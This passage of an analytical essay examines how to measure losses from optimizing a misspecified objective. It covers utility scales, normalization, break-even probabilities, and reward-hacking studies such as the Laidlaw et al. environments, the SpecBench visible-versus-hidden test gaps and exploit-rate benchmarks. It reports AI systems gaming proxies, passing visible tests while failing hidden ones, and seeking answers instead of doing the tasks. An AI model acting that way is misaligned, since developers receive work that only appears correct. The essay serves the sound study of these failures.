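| Start B, (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4 | 0.4 |

Maximizing x is as wasteful as destroying half the resources (five units) and dividing the rest sensibly. The result is 4 units worse than start A and 1 unit better than start B. B has the lowest coefficient because six of its units lie idle, even though its goods are perfectly balanced.

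The loss from A is 4 well-spent units but 8 units of x. People with no y need twice as much compensation in this example if they get only x, because that is its least useful form. The difference is far greater in the example with infinite compensation. There, (8, 1) is worth 7.8 well-spent units and (9, 0) is worth 6.0, so the optimizer wastes a further 1.8 of the nine units. That figure seems to describe the harm more fairly than either 0.6 percent or infinity, at least for people who could still redirect the resources. If the y is gone for good, it does not help them to know how little a better plan would have needed.

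### Which of these amounts can be arbitrarily large

Compensation is infinite when no amount of the good on offer can bring people back to their old utility. This can happen in a single fixed world, where the loss of utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is always finite, and it requires neither a very low lower bound nor an unbounded true utility function. When true utility rises without limit in that good, as in the ten-unit example, the compensation is always finite, though it may grow without limit from one world to another.

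An infinite compensation in x therefore shows that x is the wrong thing to offer, but shows little about how bad the change was. The "arbitrarily costly" theorem concerns the level of true utility, so this reading does not apply to it. The loss in utility and the compensation needed are equal in Neth's curved example, where true utility is x + y and either good can fully replace the other. If y can fall to −100, people who start at (2, 2) lose 99.68 units of utility and need 99.68 extra units of either good.

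The equivalent variation in x can't exceed the amount of x that people could give up at the start. If x cannot fall below zero in Neth's example, people at (2, 2) can give up only two units, and losing both would be less bad than the outcome with y at −100. The equivalent variation therefore doesn't exist for the most harmful outcomes.

Debreu's measure is always finite, because the waste can't exceed the total stock of resources, but it hardly changes once nearly everything has been wasted. In Neth's example, the limit on resources is 20, and reaching the utility of (2, 2) takes 8 of them. Of those 8, 7.7 are wasted when y can fall to −10 and just under 8 when it can fall to −100, although the loss of utility is ten times as large in the second case.

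## How the choice of utility scale changes the size of a loss

The relative size of two utility losses depends on the scale used to measure utility. In Neth's curved example, people who start at (2, 2) lose 9.68 units if y can fall to −10 and 99.68 if it can fall to −100. Passing true utility through a sigmoid function leaves the ranking of states unchanged but changes the losses to 0.979 and 0.982.

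### What utility numbers can mean

If people can only say which of two states is better, their utility is a ranking, and any function that puts the states in the same order represents it equally well. The sign of a difference in utility shows which state is better, but the size of the difference has no meaning.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles contain more information than a ranking of outcomes. If a person's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles as the person does. Suppose someone at start A in the ten-unit example is indifferent between staying there and a gamble with an 82.5 percent chance of the optimum and a 17.5 percent chance of the proxy outcome. Any such function for this person must place A 82.5 percent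 of the way up from the proxy outcome to the optimum. As Skalse and colleagues note, two functions represent the same preferences between gambles only if one is an affine rescaling of the other.

Utility is then an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. Utility would have a true zero, as length and mass do, only if some state were worth exactly nothing, and preferences between gambles do not identify such a state. In the ten-unit example, (0, 0) has a utility of 0 only because the formula contains no added constant.

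| Statement | What it requires | Changes to u that leave it true |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy outcome is worse than the start | A ranking | Any strictly increasing function of u |
| One loss is twice as large as another | An interval scale | au + b, with a above 0 |
| The optimizer destroyed 90% of the value | A true zero | au, with a above 0 |

Here is the ten-unit example on four scales:

| Scale | Optimum | Start A | Proxy outcome | Start B | Proxy outcome as a share of the optimum | Loss from A divided by loss against the optimum |
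|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4.47 | 4.24 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 71% | 0.82 |
| u − 3 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 0.16 | −0.17 | 11% | 0.82 |
| u + 100 | 104.47 | 104.24 | 103.16 | 102.83 | 99% | 0.82 |
| u² | 20 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 50% | 0.80 |

The ranking is the same in every row. The share of the optimum's utility that survives is 71, 11 or 99 percent depending only on the constant added to u, so none of these figures measures the harm unless something fixes the zero. The last column is the same in the first three rows because adding a constant doesn't change differences. Squaring does change them, so someone who knows only the ranking can't choose between 0.82 and 0.80. Even the loss of 1.31 against the optimum depends on the unit, since multiplying u by a thousand makes it 1,310.

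Measuring compensation, by contrast, requires only a ranking of outcomes. People moved from (8, 2) to (10, 0) need 8 more units of x because (18, 0) is exactly as good as (8, 2), which is true on all four scales. Amounts of x also have a true zero, so one compensation can be twice another. Debreu's coefficient doesn't depend on the scale either, because it compares quantities of resources that leave people equally well off.

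### How much structure Neth's conditions need

Neth proves that the compactness condition of the "arbitrarily costly" theorem still holds after affine rescaling. If v = au + b, the states with v of at least some level are the states with u of at least another level, so the condition requires the same sets to be compact for both. The sigmoid breaks the condition because it bounds utility below. Some non-affine changes preserve it, such as cubing x + y in the curved example, because the cube can still fall without limit.

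Actual Balance still holds under any strictly increasing transformation of utility, since it only ranks the starting state above certain other states. Neth adds that the ranking need not be complete. A hospital could satisfy the condition even if nobody could say which of two very different improvements to the hospital would be better.

Minimal Balance requires even less, because it concerns only the best states. If we assign utility 1 to (5, 5) in the ten-unit example and 0 to every other state, Minimal Balance still holds, since the only best state contains some y. But Actual Balance no longer holds at start A, which is now no better than (10, 0).

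Neth counts these results in favour of the two Balance conditions, because people who doubt that value has precise quantities can accept them. However, the conditions establish only that there is a loss. To decide whether a better objective is worth its cost, Neth assumes that utility and cost are fixed up to affine rescaling. The two must share a unit, so if we double every utility, we must also double the cost. Adding a constant to utility does not change the cost.

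### The break-even probability

An interval scale is enough to compare the possible gain from optimizing with the possible loss. Suppose people can keep the starting state s₀ or run an optimizer whose objective may be wrong. With probability q it is misspecified, and the optimizer leads to the proxy outcome p. Otherwise it is correct, and the optimizer reaches the optimum s*. The expected utility of running it is

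(1 − q) × u(s*) + q × u(p)

Setting this equal to u(s₀) and solving for q gives

q = (u(s*) − u(s₀)) / (u(s*) − u(p))

Running the optimizer is the better choice if the chance of misspecification is below the break-even probability, and keeping the starting state is better if it is above. In Neth's terms, the break-even probability is 1 minus the ratio of the actual proxy loss to the ideal proxy loss. Both losses are differences in u, so adding a constant to u changes neither, and multiplying u by a positive number changes both in the same proportion. The break-even probability therefore stays the same.

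From start A, the break-even probability that the objective is wrong is 0.23 divided by 1.31, or about 17.5 percent. From start B, the formula gives 1.25. A probability can't exceed 1, so people at B gain from running the optimizer even if its objective is certain to be wrong. The formula gives exactly 1 for people who start at (2.5, 2.5), because that state is as good as the proxy outcome.

The formula assumes that a system with the right objective would reach the optimum. It may fall short, for example because its developers limit how far it can move from its original behaviour. If the right objective would take people only from (8, 2) to (7, 3), the break-even probability at A drops from 17.5 to 11 percent. The formula also assumes that only one kind of mistake is possible. If there are several, u(p) should be the average true utility of their outcomes, weighted by how likely each mistake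 is.

The break-even probability also depends on the baseline. In the earlier example of a world that needs upkeep, the starting state is (3, 3), but people would reach (4, 4) if they did the upkeep themselves. The formula gives 77 percent with (3, 3) as the baseline and 36 percent with (4, 4). The lower figure is relevant to deciding whether to hand over the upkeep.

A measure without units can't show how much is at stake. If two worlds have the same states but people in one care a thousand times as much about everything, the break-even probability is the same in both. Someone with a limited budget for improving objectives would still want to know in which world people care more.

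### Why risk attitudes limit the choice of scale

If people had only a ranking, they could replace x + y in the curved example with its sigmoid, and no loss could exceed 1. "Arbitrarily costly" would then be a feature of the formula and not of the world. Preferences between gambles remove this freedom, because the two functions recommend different choices. The table shows both for people who start at (2, 2):

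| Lower bound of y | Loss against the optimum, x + y | Break-even probability, x + y | Loss against the optimum, sigmoid | Break-even probability, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | above 1 | 0.013 | above 1 |
| −1 | 3.36 | 79% | 0.035 | 48% |
| −10 | 12.32 | 21% | 0.995 | 1.7% |
| −100 | 102.32 | 2.6% | 0.999 | 1.7% |

With x + y, the break-even probability approaches zero as the lower bound falls. This gives "arbitrarily costly" a meaning that doesn't depend on units, which is that for any chance of misspecification, however small, there is a world in which that chance is too high to accept. With the sigmoid, the break-even probability never falls below about 1.67 percent. x + y can't represent the preferences of someone who would run the optimizer at a 1 percent risk of misspecification however far y could fall.

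Using a bounded utility scale can reduce the measured loss and also lower the acceptable risk. When y can fall to −10, the loss is 12.32 on the unbounded scale and less than 1 on the bounded one, but the highest acceptable chance of misspecification is much lower on the bounded scale. The sigmoid is almost flat at high values, so reaching the optimum adds little utility for people who are already at (2, 2), while the proxy outcome would take away nearly all the utility they have.

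The same is true in the ten-unit example, where the 17.5 percent figure applies only to people whose choices between gambles match √x + √y. Replacing u with u¹⁰ or −1/u¹⁰ preserves the ranking, but the first raises the break-even probability at A to 42 percent and the second lowers it to 2.2 percent. Finding out which figure applies would require asking people what risks they would take.

### Putting several people on one scale

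A person's choices between gambles don't determine the unit or the zero of their utility scale. This hardly matters for a single person, but adding up several people's losses requires a common unit. Voting theorists usually adopt one by convention. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes the unit-sum convention, under which each person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. Under the unit-range convention, each person's worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1.

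Without such a convention, a voting rule that sees only rankings could do arbitrarily badly, because one voter might care a million times more than all the others together. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best available utility to the utility achieved, and *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that its model needs normalization to keep this ratio finite. Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1, which is a weaker assumption than either convention.

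The best option can differ between the unit-range and unit-sum conventions. Suppose five people choose between a, b and c. Two of them value a at 1 and both b and c at 0. The other three value a at 0, b at 1 and c at 0.9. These utilities already satisfy the unit-range convention. To satisfy unit-sum, we divide the last three people's utilities by 1.9.

| Convention | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c | Loss from choosing a | Loss from choosing b |
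|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-range | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit-sum | 2 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

Choosing b is optimal under unit-range but not under unit-sum, although nobody's preferences have changed. Unit-sum gives less weight to b because b's supporters would also be happy with c. Adding a fourth option just like c would lower the total for b further, to 1.07, even if nobody intended to choose the new option.

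Unit-range normalization avoids this problem, but it treats everyone's best and worst options as equally far apart. A person who barely cares about the decision then counts as much as one whose livelihood depends on it. That may be fair in a voting rule, but it needs to be justified as a way to measure how much people lost. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* raises the question of what justifies normalizing when people's real utilities are not normalized.

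### Measuring from the worst outcome

Computer scientists have a similar choice when they judge an algorithm that finds only approximate solutions. The usual approximation ratio compares the value found with the best value. The differential approximation ratio measures both from the worst solution:

(value found − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

*On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013), a paper about which data to discard when a system is overloaded, defines two corresponding errors. One measures the shortfall as a share of the maximum, and the other measures it as a share of the maximum minus the minimum.

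Suppose a city with 100 junctions wants a guard at one end or the other of every street. Fifty guards would be enough, but a planning program uses 98, which is within a factor of two of the minimum. If we instead count the junctions left without a guard, the program leaves 2 out of a possible 50, or only 4 percent. The differential ratio is 4 percent either way, because the worst plan puts a guard at all 100 junctions, and the program saves 2 of the 50 guards it could have saved.

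In the ten-unit example, the worst state is (0, 0), so the proxy outcome has a differential ratio of 71 percent. Adding a constant to every utility no longer changes the ratio, because the worst state's utility shifts by the same amount. But the ratio now depends on a state that neither the optimizer nor anyone else would choose. If a disaster with a utility of −100 were also feasible, the ratio would rise to 99 percent, the same figure we got by adding 100 to every utility.

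Dividing by the range also limits the loss in the curved example to 100 percent, because the worst state gets worse along with the proxy outcome. If x cannot fall below zero, the loss against the optimum is 36 percent of the range when the lower bound on y is 0, 74 percent when it is −10, and 96 percent when it is −100.

### Range and variance across moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is correct face the same problem as someone adding up several people's utilities. One proposal is to choose the option with the highest expected "choice-worthiness", which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, averaged over the theories and weighted by how likely each is to be true. This requires a common unit for very different theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares several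 ways of setting one. Range normalization gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Variance normalization gives every theory the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its options' values from their mean.

In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie gives 99 percent credence to a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives 1 percent to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Under range normalization, the lie is as bad for absolutism as the worst possible outcome is for utilitarianism, so her 1 percent credence in absolutism is enough to rule out lying. They point out that even a credence of 0.000001 percent would be enough, and they find this incredible.

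Variance could reverse the verdict. Suppose that absolutism places half of all options at the top of its scale and half at the bottom. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is half the range, so the loss from lying is two standard deviations. Suppose also that few options affect many lives, and that the utilitarian theory's standard deviation is 100 lives. Saving a family of four gains 0.04 standard deviations. Weighted by Sophie's credences, the loss from lying is 0.02 and the gain is about 0.04, so she should lie.

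A loss measured in standard deviations of true utility is also less sensitive to rare extremes than one measured as a share of the range. If every feasible state in the ten-unit example counts equally, the standard deviation is 0.72, and the loss against the optimum is 1.81 standard deviations. Adding the disaster worth −100, with a weight of one in a million, lowers the loss only to 1.79 standard deviations, but lowers it from 29 percent of the range to 1.3 percent. But to calculate the standard deviation, someone has to decide how much weight each state gets, and equal weights are only one possibility.

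Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend variance normalization with a principle of "equal say", that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. A theory that scores all options equally has no influence on a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. With ordinary geometric distance, this measure is the standard deviation, but with a distance that depends only on the largest gap, the same argument supports range normalization. They prefer variance partly because a second argument, based on voting power, also supports it. A collaborator was less satisfied, writing in the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that the search for a principled method had "in a certain sense" failed.

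A theory's utilities can be normalized within each decision or across all the decisions a person might face. Normalizing within each decision can lead to cycles, in which the method recommends A over B, B over C and C over A. It also gives every decision the same stakes under every theory. Expressing a proxy's harm as a share of what was possible in each world hides differences in stakes too, because a wasted afternoon and a ruined planet can both count as a 90 percent loss.

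### Distances between reward functions

Machine learning researchers normalize reward functions in order to compare them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, which works in two steps:

1. Remove "potential shaping", a pattern of bonuses and penalties that cancel out along the way and so don't affect which policies are best.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

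Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another reward. But scale still affects the bound on regret that Gleave and colleagues derive from their correlation-based distance, because the bound is proportional to the overall size of the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues object that this size can be huge even when the agent's actions make little difference. Suppose the worst policy earns 500 and the best earns 501. A policy that earns 500.1 loses only 0.18 percent of the best total, but 90 percent of the gap between worst and best. Their STARC bounds limit the second figure, so the bounds use a form of range normalization.

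A normalized distance is also easy to misread as a share of value lost. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that a STARC distance near 0 means two rewards rank policies in almost the same way, and a distance near 1 means they rank them in almost opposite ways. Almost all reward functions are at a distance of about 0.5 from any given one, so a proxy at that distance is about as good a guide as an unrelated reward function.

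The choice of scale can even determine whether a proxy passes a safety test. For finite worlds, Cross and colleagues use a calibrated scale, on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 the best, whether or not anyone can reach them. For continuous worlds, they rescale each value function so that its worst state is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. Applying both conventions to their railway junction gives:

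| Setting of the switches | People, calibrated | Agent, calibrated | People, rescaled | Agent, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the calibrated scale, the agent passes a test that allows disagreement on a quarter of the states. After rescaling, it disagrees with people about all four settings and fails, although its preferences between gambles have not changed.

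## Experiments with misspecified rewards under each baseline

The baseline can also affect whether an experiment counts as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter definition, under which a policy that optimizes a proxy is reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a "base policy", such as the way people drive now.

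In the ten-unit example, the proxy x is hackable in the first sense wherever people start, because (10, 0) has more x than (5, 5) but less true utility. Moving to (10, 0) is reward hacking in the second sense if the base policy would keep people at (8, 2), but not if it would keep them at (2, 2).

### Any reversal of ranking

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward and the proxy each assign a value to every room, and a policy's score under each is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Several policies can tie for the highest proxy score, so the table gives the lowest true reward among those tied.

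| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable | Lowest true reward when the proxy is at its maximum | Highest possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the pair is unhackable, but the robot may still leave the kitchen dirty, for a loss of 1 against the optimum. In the last row, the pair is hackable because the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen. But a robot that maximizes this proxy cleans all three rooms and loses nothing. So whether a proxy is hackable does not determine whether maximizing it causes a loss against the optimum. Unhackability does prevent a loss against the robot's current policy, provided that policy does not already maximize the proxy. Maximizing the proxy then raises the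 proxy score, so true reward cannot fall.

The definition is strict because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. A proxy is therefore safe only if no increase in its score could lower the true reward. Almost nothing passes this test once policies can involve chance. For example, the unhackable pair in the first row becomes hackable, because switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are allowed, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them is constant.

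Later papers sometimes attribute a stronger definition to them. For example, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes their definition of reward hacking as a strict fall in expected true reward when a system optimizes the proxy. The original formal definition requires only that such a fall be possible for some pair of policies, which is true of nearly every proxy.

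### Worse than the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues want a definition that excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the negative of the true reward. So they require the proxy to have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy encounters. For example, average speed correlates with short commutes as long as cars behave as human drivers do.

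The other is a merely mediocre policy. A language model whose responses fall short of the best but are not obviously bad is not necessarily reward hacking in their view, so they need a threshold. They choose the base policy's true reward because a designer whose optimized system does worse than that "may be better off simply using the base policy". People at start A face the same choice between running the optimizer and leaving things alone.

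Their main theorem limits how much true reward can fall. It measures both rewards in standard deviations over what the base policy encounters. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which takes the squared change in how often each state and action occurs, divides it by how often the base policy produces them, and adds up the results. The gain in true reward is then at least

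(g − √((1 − r²)D)) / r

The proof has three steps:

1. Split the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r².
2. Switching to the new policy can change the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²)D), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The rest of the gain in the proxy must come from r times the true reward. Dividing by r gives the bound.

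Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gains one standard deviation. If D is 1, true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If D is 4, true reward may fall, but by no more than 0.25 standard deviations. The theorem applies only to policies that do nothing the base policy never does. Affine rescaling of either reward does not change the bound. Calculating a standard deviation requires weights, and the base policy supplies them, so no one has to choose them.

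The theorem limits the loss against the optimum only if we know how far the base policy is from it. If the base policy is 2 standard deviations below the optimum and the bound guarantees a gain of 0.5 standard deviations, the new policy is at most 1.5 below. But the guaranteed gain may be zero. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which the bound is never positive, even though another policy would improve both rewards.

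### Five environments and two baselines

They test the definition in five environments:

| Environment | True reward | Proxy | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: cars merge onto a highway | Short commutes | Average speed | Imitates a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic: a policy sets lockdown levels | Includes the political cost of restrictions | Omits the political cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
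| Glucose: a policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient | Low health risk | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Imitates a tuned controller |
| Language model: a chatbot answers prompts | Score from a large reward model | Score from a small reward model | The chatbot before reinforcement learning |
| Gridworld: a robot waters tomatoes | Tomatoes watered | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10 percent random actions |

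In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing the proxy without restraint made the true reward lower than under the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for instance, a car stopped on the on-ramp and blocked the vehicles behind it, which let highway traffic move faster.

For the four environments other than the language model, they also trained policies on the true reward. The first three columns of figures below are their medians over five training runs. The proxy-trained policy's losses and the break-even probabilities are calculated from these medians, using the policy trained on the true reward in place of the optimum.

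| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Loss against base policy | Loss against policy trained on true reward | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 55.10 | 56.45 | 2.4% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 17.31 | 26.92 | 36% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 526.4 | 555.6 | 5.3% |
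| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 3.51 | 6.19 | 43% |

The losses in different rows are in different units, so we can compare only the break-even probabilities across rows. In the traffic simulation, the two losses are nearly equal because ordinary driving is close to the best measured result. The right objective would gain only 1.35 over ordinary driving, and one failure would cancel the gains from about 41 successes. In the gridworld, one failure would cancel the gains from only 1.3 successes, so a designer could accept a much higher chance of having the wrong objective.

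Some of these figures are rough. Results for the proxy-trained pandemic policies varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.86. A result one standard deviation better or worse would put the break-even probability at 48 or 28 percent, respectively. The traffic loss depends on when the simulation ends. Laidlaw and colleagues note that true reward keeps falling while the cars on the ramp wait, so a longer simulation would presumably show a larger loss. The time limit caps the loss here, as the lower bound of an attribute does in the "arbitrarily costly" theorem.

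They then tried to prevent the harm by penalizing divergence from the base policy. With the best penalty for each environment, true reward rose above the base policy's level in all five, so by their definition the reward hacking was gone. Measured against the policy trained on the true reward, the penalized policies achieved 84 percent of the available gain in traffic and 86 percent in glucose, but only 21 percent in the pandemic simulation, where a loss of 7.59 remained. These are favourable cases, because choosing the best penalty requires knowing the true reward. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the best traffic method would have scored −54.35 instead of −1.15.

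### Two limits on the measured optimum

For the language model, optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, a loss of 7.21 against the base policy. The loss against the optimum is unknown. The "true" reward is the output of a reward model that stands in for human judgment. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

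The best penalized policy reached 16.94. On the stand-in's scale, the loss against the optimum is therefore at least 7.78 and the break-even probability at least 7.3 percent. However, the scale can be exploited, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better responses. Another language model chose the penalized policy's responses over the base policy's in only 52.8 percent of comparisons.

In the gridworld, a policy trained on the proxy with a penalty scored 9.17 on the true reward, more than the 8.54 of the policy trained on the true reward itself, so 8.54 understates the optimum. Replacing it with 9.17 gives a loss against the optimum of at least 6.82 and a break-even probability of at least 49 percent. The optimum may also be understated in the other three environments, since training on the true reward finds only the best policy that the algorithm can reach. A higher optimum always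 raises the break-even probability, so all four break-even probabilities in the table are lower bounds.

Even so, 43 percent is the more useful figure for someone deciding whether to train on an objective that may be wrong. If the objective turned out to be right, they could expect the same training method to reach 8.54, even if better policies exist.

The gridworld also shows how much the definition depends on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues added random actions to their base policy to leave room for improvement. With enough random actions, the base policy would have scored below 2.35, and the same proxy-trained robot would no longer have counted as reward hacking.

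Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the same four simulations, but put the results on a common scale. A reference policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 1. On this scale, the proxy-trained policies in the table above would score about −41 in traffic, −18 in glucose, −1.8 in the pandemic and −1.3 in the gridworld. The scale shows both losses at once, but the main plots cut off everything below −1, so these four policies would look equally bad. (The appendix gives unscaled results.)

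Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct a proxy by collecting preferences between the behaviour it produces and the reference policy's behaviour. Under strong assumptions, including noiseless preferences, they prove that once the resulting policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, and also as Skalse and colleagues define it if only the resulting policy and the reference policy are considered. In a small example from their paper, the correction stops at a policy that is better than the reference but worse than the optimum, so only the loss against the optimum remains.

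### Curves that rise and fall

Two earlier papers plotted well-known curves of true reward as optimization increases, but they used different zero points. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They set the initial language model's average gold reward to 0 and the variance to 1, so the height of a curve is the gain over the initial model in standard deviations.

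The gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. When the proxy picked the best of n responses, the curve followed d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. On this formula, the model stays better than the initial model until the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the formula was d(α − β log d), and the factor is about 7.4. A model far past its peak may therefore still be better than the initial model. Larger proxy models led to better gold scores, so the peak for a given proxy is not the optimum.

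*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the work of Gao and colleagues as the closest empirical precursor to its own, but points out that they varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, scored policies in small simulated environments from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. They measured the drop from the highest score to the final score, and found a drop in 19.3 percent of experiments. This drop measures neither the loss against the status quo nor the loss against the optimum. An agent that starts at 0.5, peaks at 0.9 and ends at 0.7 has a drop of 0.2, but it has gained 0.2 since the start. An agent that climbs steadily to 0.6 has no drop, but it is 0.4 short of the best policy.

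### Current language models and agents

Recent measurements mostly report either a gap between two scores or a rate of misbehaviour. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was writing an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which check features one at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. The "reward hacking gap" is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

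This gap is close to a loss against the optimum. Every task comes with a reference program that passes all the tests, so the best hidden pass rate is 100 percent. An agent's shortfall from 100 percent equals the gap plus the share of visible tests it fails, and the agents failed very few. With the agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, so its programs failed at least that share of the hidden tests. The gap would be misleading for a weak agent, because one that passed 40 percent of both the visible and the hidden tests would have a gap of zero and a shortfall of 60 points.

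The gaps tended to be larger for longer programs. Their 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. On tasks of more than 25,000 lines, the worst gap was 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

The loss against the starting state cannot be computed from the gap alone, because it also depends on how many hidden tests the agent's initial placeholder code passes. If that code passes none, no agent can do worse than the start on the hidden tests, and even a gap of 100 points leaves the developer no worse off than before, apart from the cost of running the agent and the risk of trusting the result. The code the developer would have written without the agent is a more demanding baseline, but the benchmark does not measure it.

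Zhao and colleagues also found that the gap persisted with further search and grew in several settings. A growing gap may mean that the hidden pass rate fell, or only that it rose more slowly than the visible one. Only a fall would be a loss against the earlier version of the program.

Wang and colleagues define a similar quantity for single outputs, the "proxy gap", which is the true reward minus the proxy reward. It uses neither baseline and requires both rewards to be on the same scale, as the two pass rates in SpecBench are.

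Other studies count exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0 percent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Opus 4.5 failed 11.5 percent of the tasks despite its 0 percent exploit rate, so an agent that never exploits can still fall short of the best result. In *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly all the coding models tested tried to find the answers to hard tasks instead of working them out, but counting attempts does not measure how much true reward was lost.

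Converting an exploit rate into a loss requires the true reward of an exploited run, of an honest run and of not using the model. Suppose every run without an exploit succeeds. If the ratio of the harm from an exploit to the gain from a success were the same as in the traffic simulation, an exploit rate above 2.4 percent would make the model worse than not using it. At the gridworld's ratio, a model with an exploit rate of 13.9 percent would still be well worth using.

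## Baselines in arguments that human value is fragile

Researchers can score both a simulated traffic jam and ordinary driving, then calculate how much worse the jam is. Nobody has such scores for the long-term future. Writers who argue that a slightly wrong objective would ruin that future use words such as "valueless" and "catastrophe", and readers have to work out which baseline they are using.

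Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system that reliably inherits human morals in detail shapes it. He imagines three minds, each of which has nearly all human values but lacks one:

- A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time.
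- A mind that wants good feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either.
- A mind that doesn't value subjective experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky thinks there is more than one human value whose loss alone would make the future "null", but he doesn't think every omission would be this bad.

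### Almost nothing, compared with what?

Yudkowsky never compares these futures with the present. His wording suggests several other comparisons:

| Yudkowsky's words | What they compare the future with |
|---|---|
| "almost nothing of worth" | A value of zero |
| "might as well not be" | No universe at all |
| "Something whose loss you wouldn't mourn" | The same future not happening |
| "what the Future looks like if things go right" | A good future |
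| "something greater than the past" | The past, but as a hope that some humans have, not as a prediction |
| "the Future crashes" | Unclear, since he doesn't say what it falls from |

If "almost nothing" means a value close to that of an empty universe, such a future is worse than today for anyone who thinks the present world is clearly better than an empty one. But the phrase can also mean very little compared with what was possible. The minds in Yudkowsky's examples control everything in their light cone, the region of space that a signal from them could ever reach. Compared with the best use of all that matter, life on Earth today is almost nothing too. A future could therefore contain "almost nothing of worth" in this relative sense and still be far better than the present.

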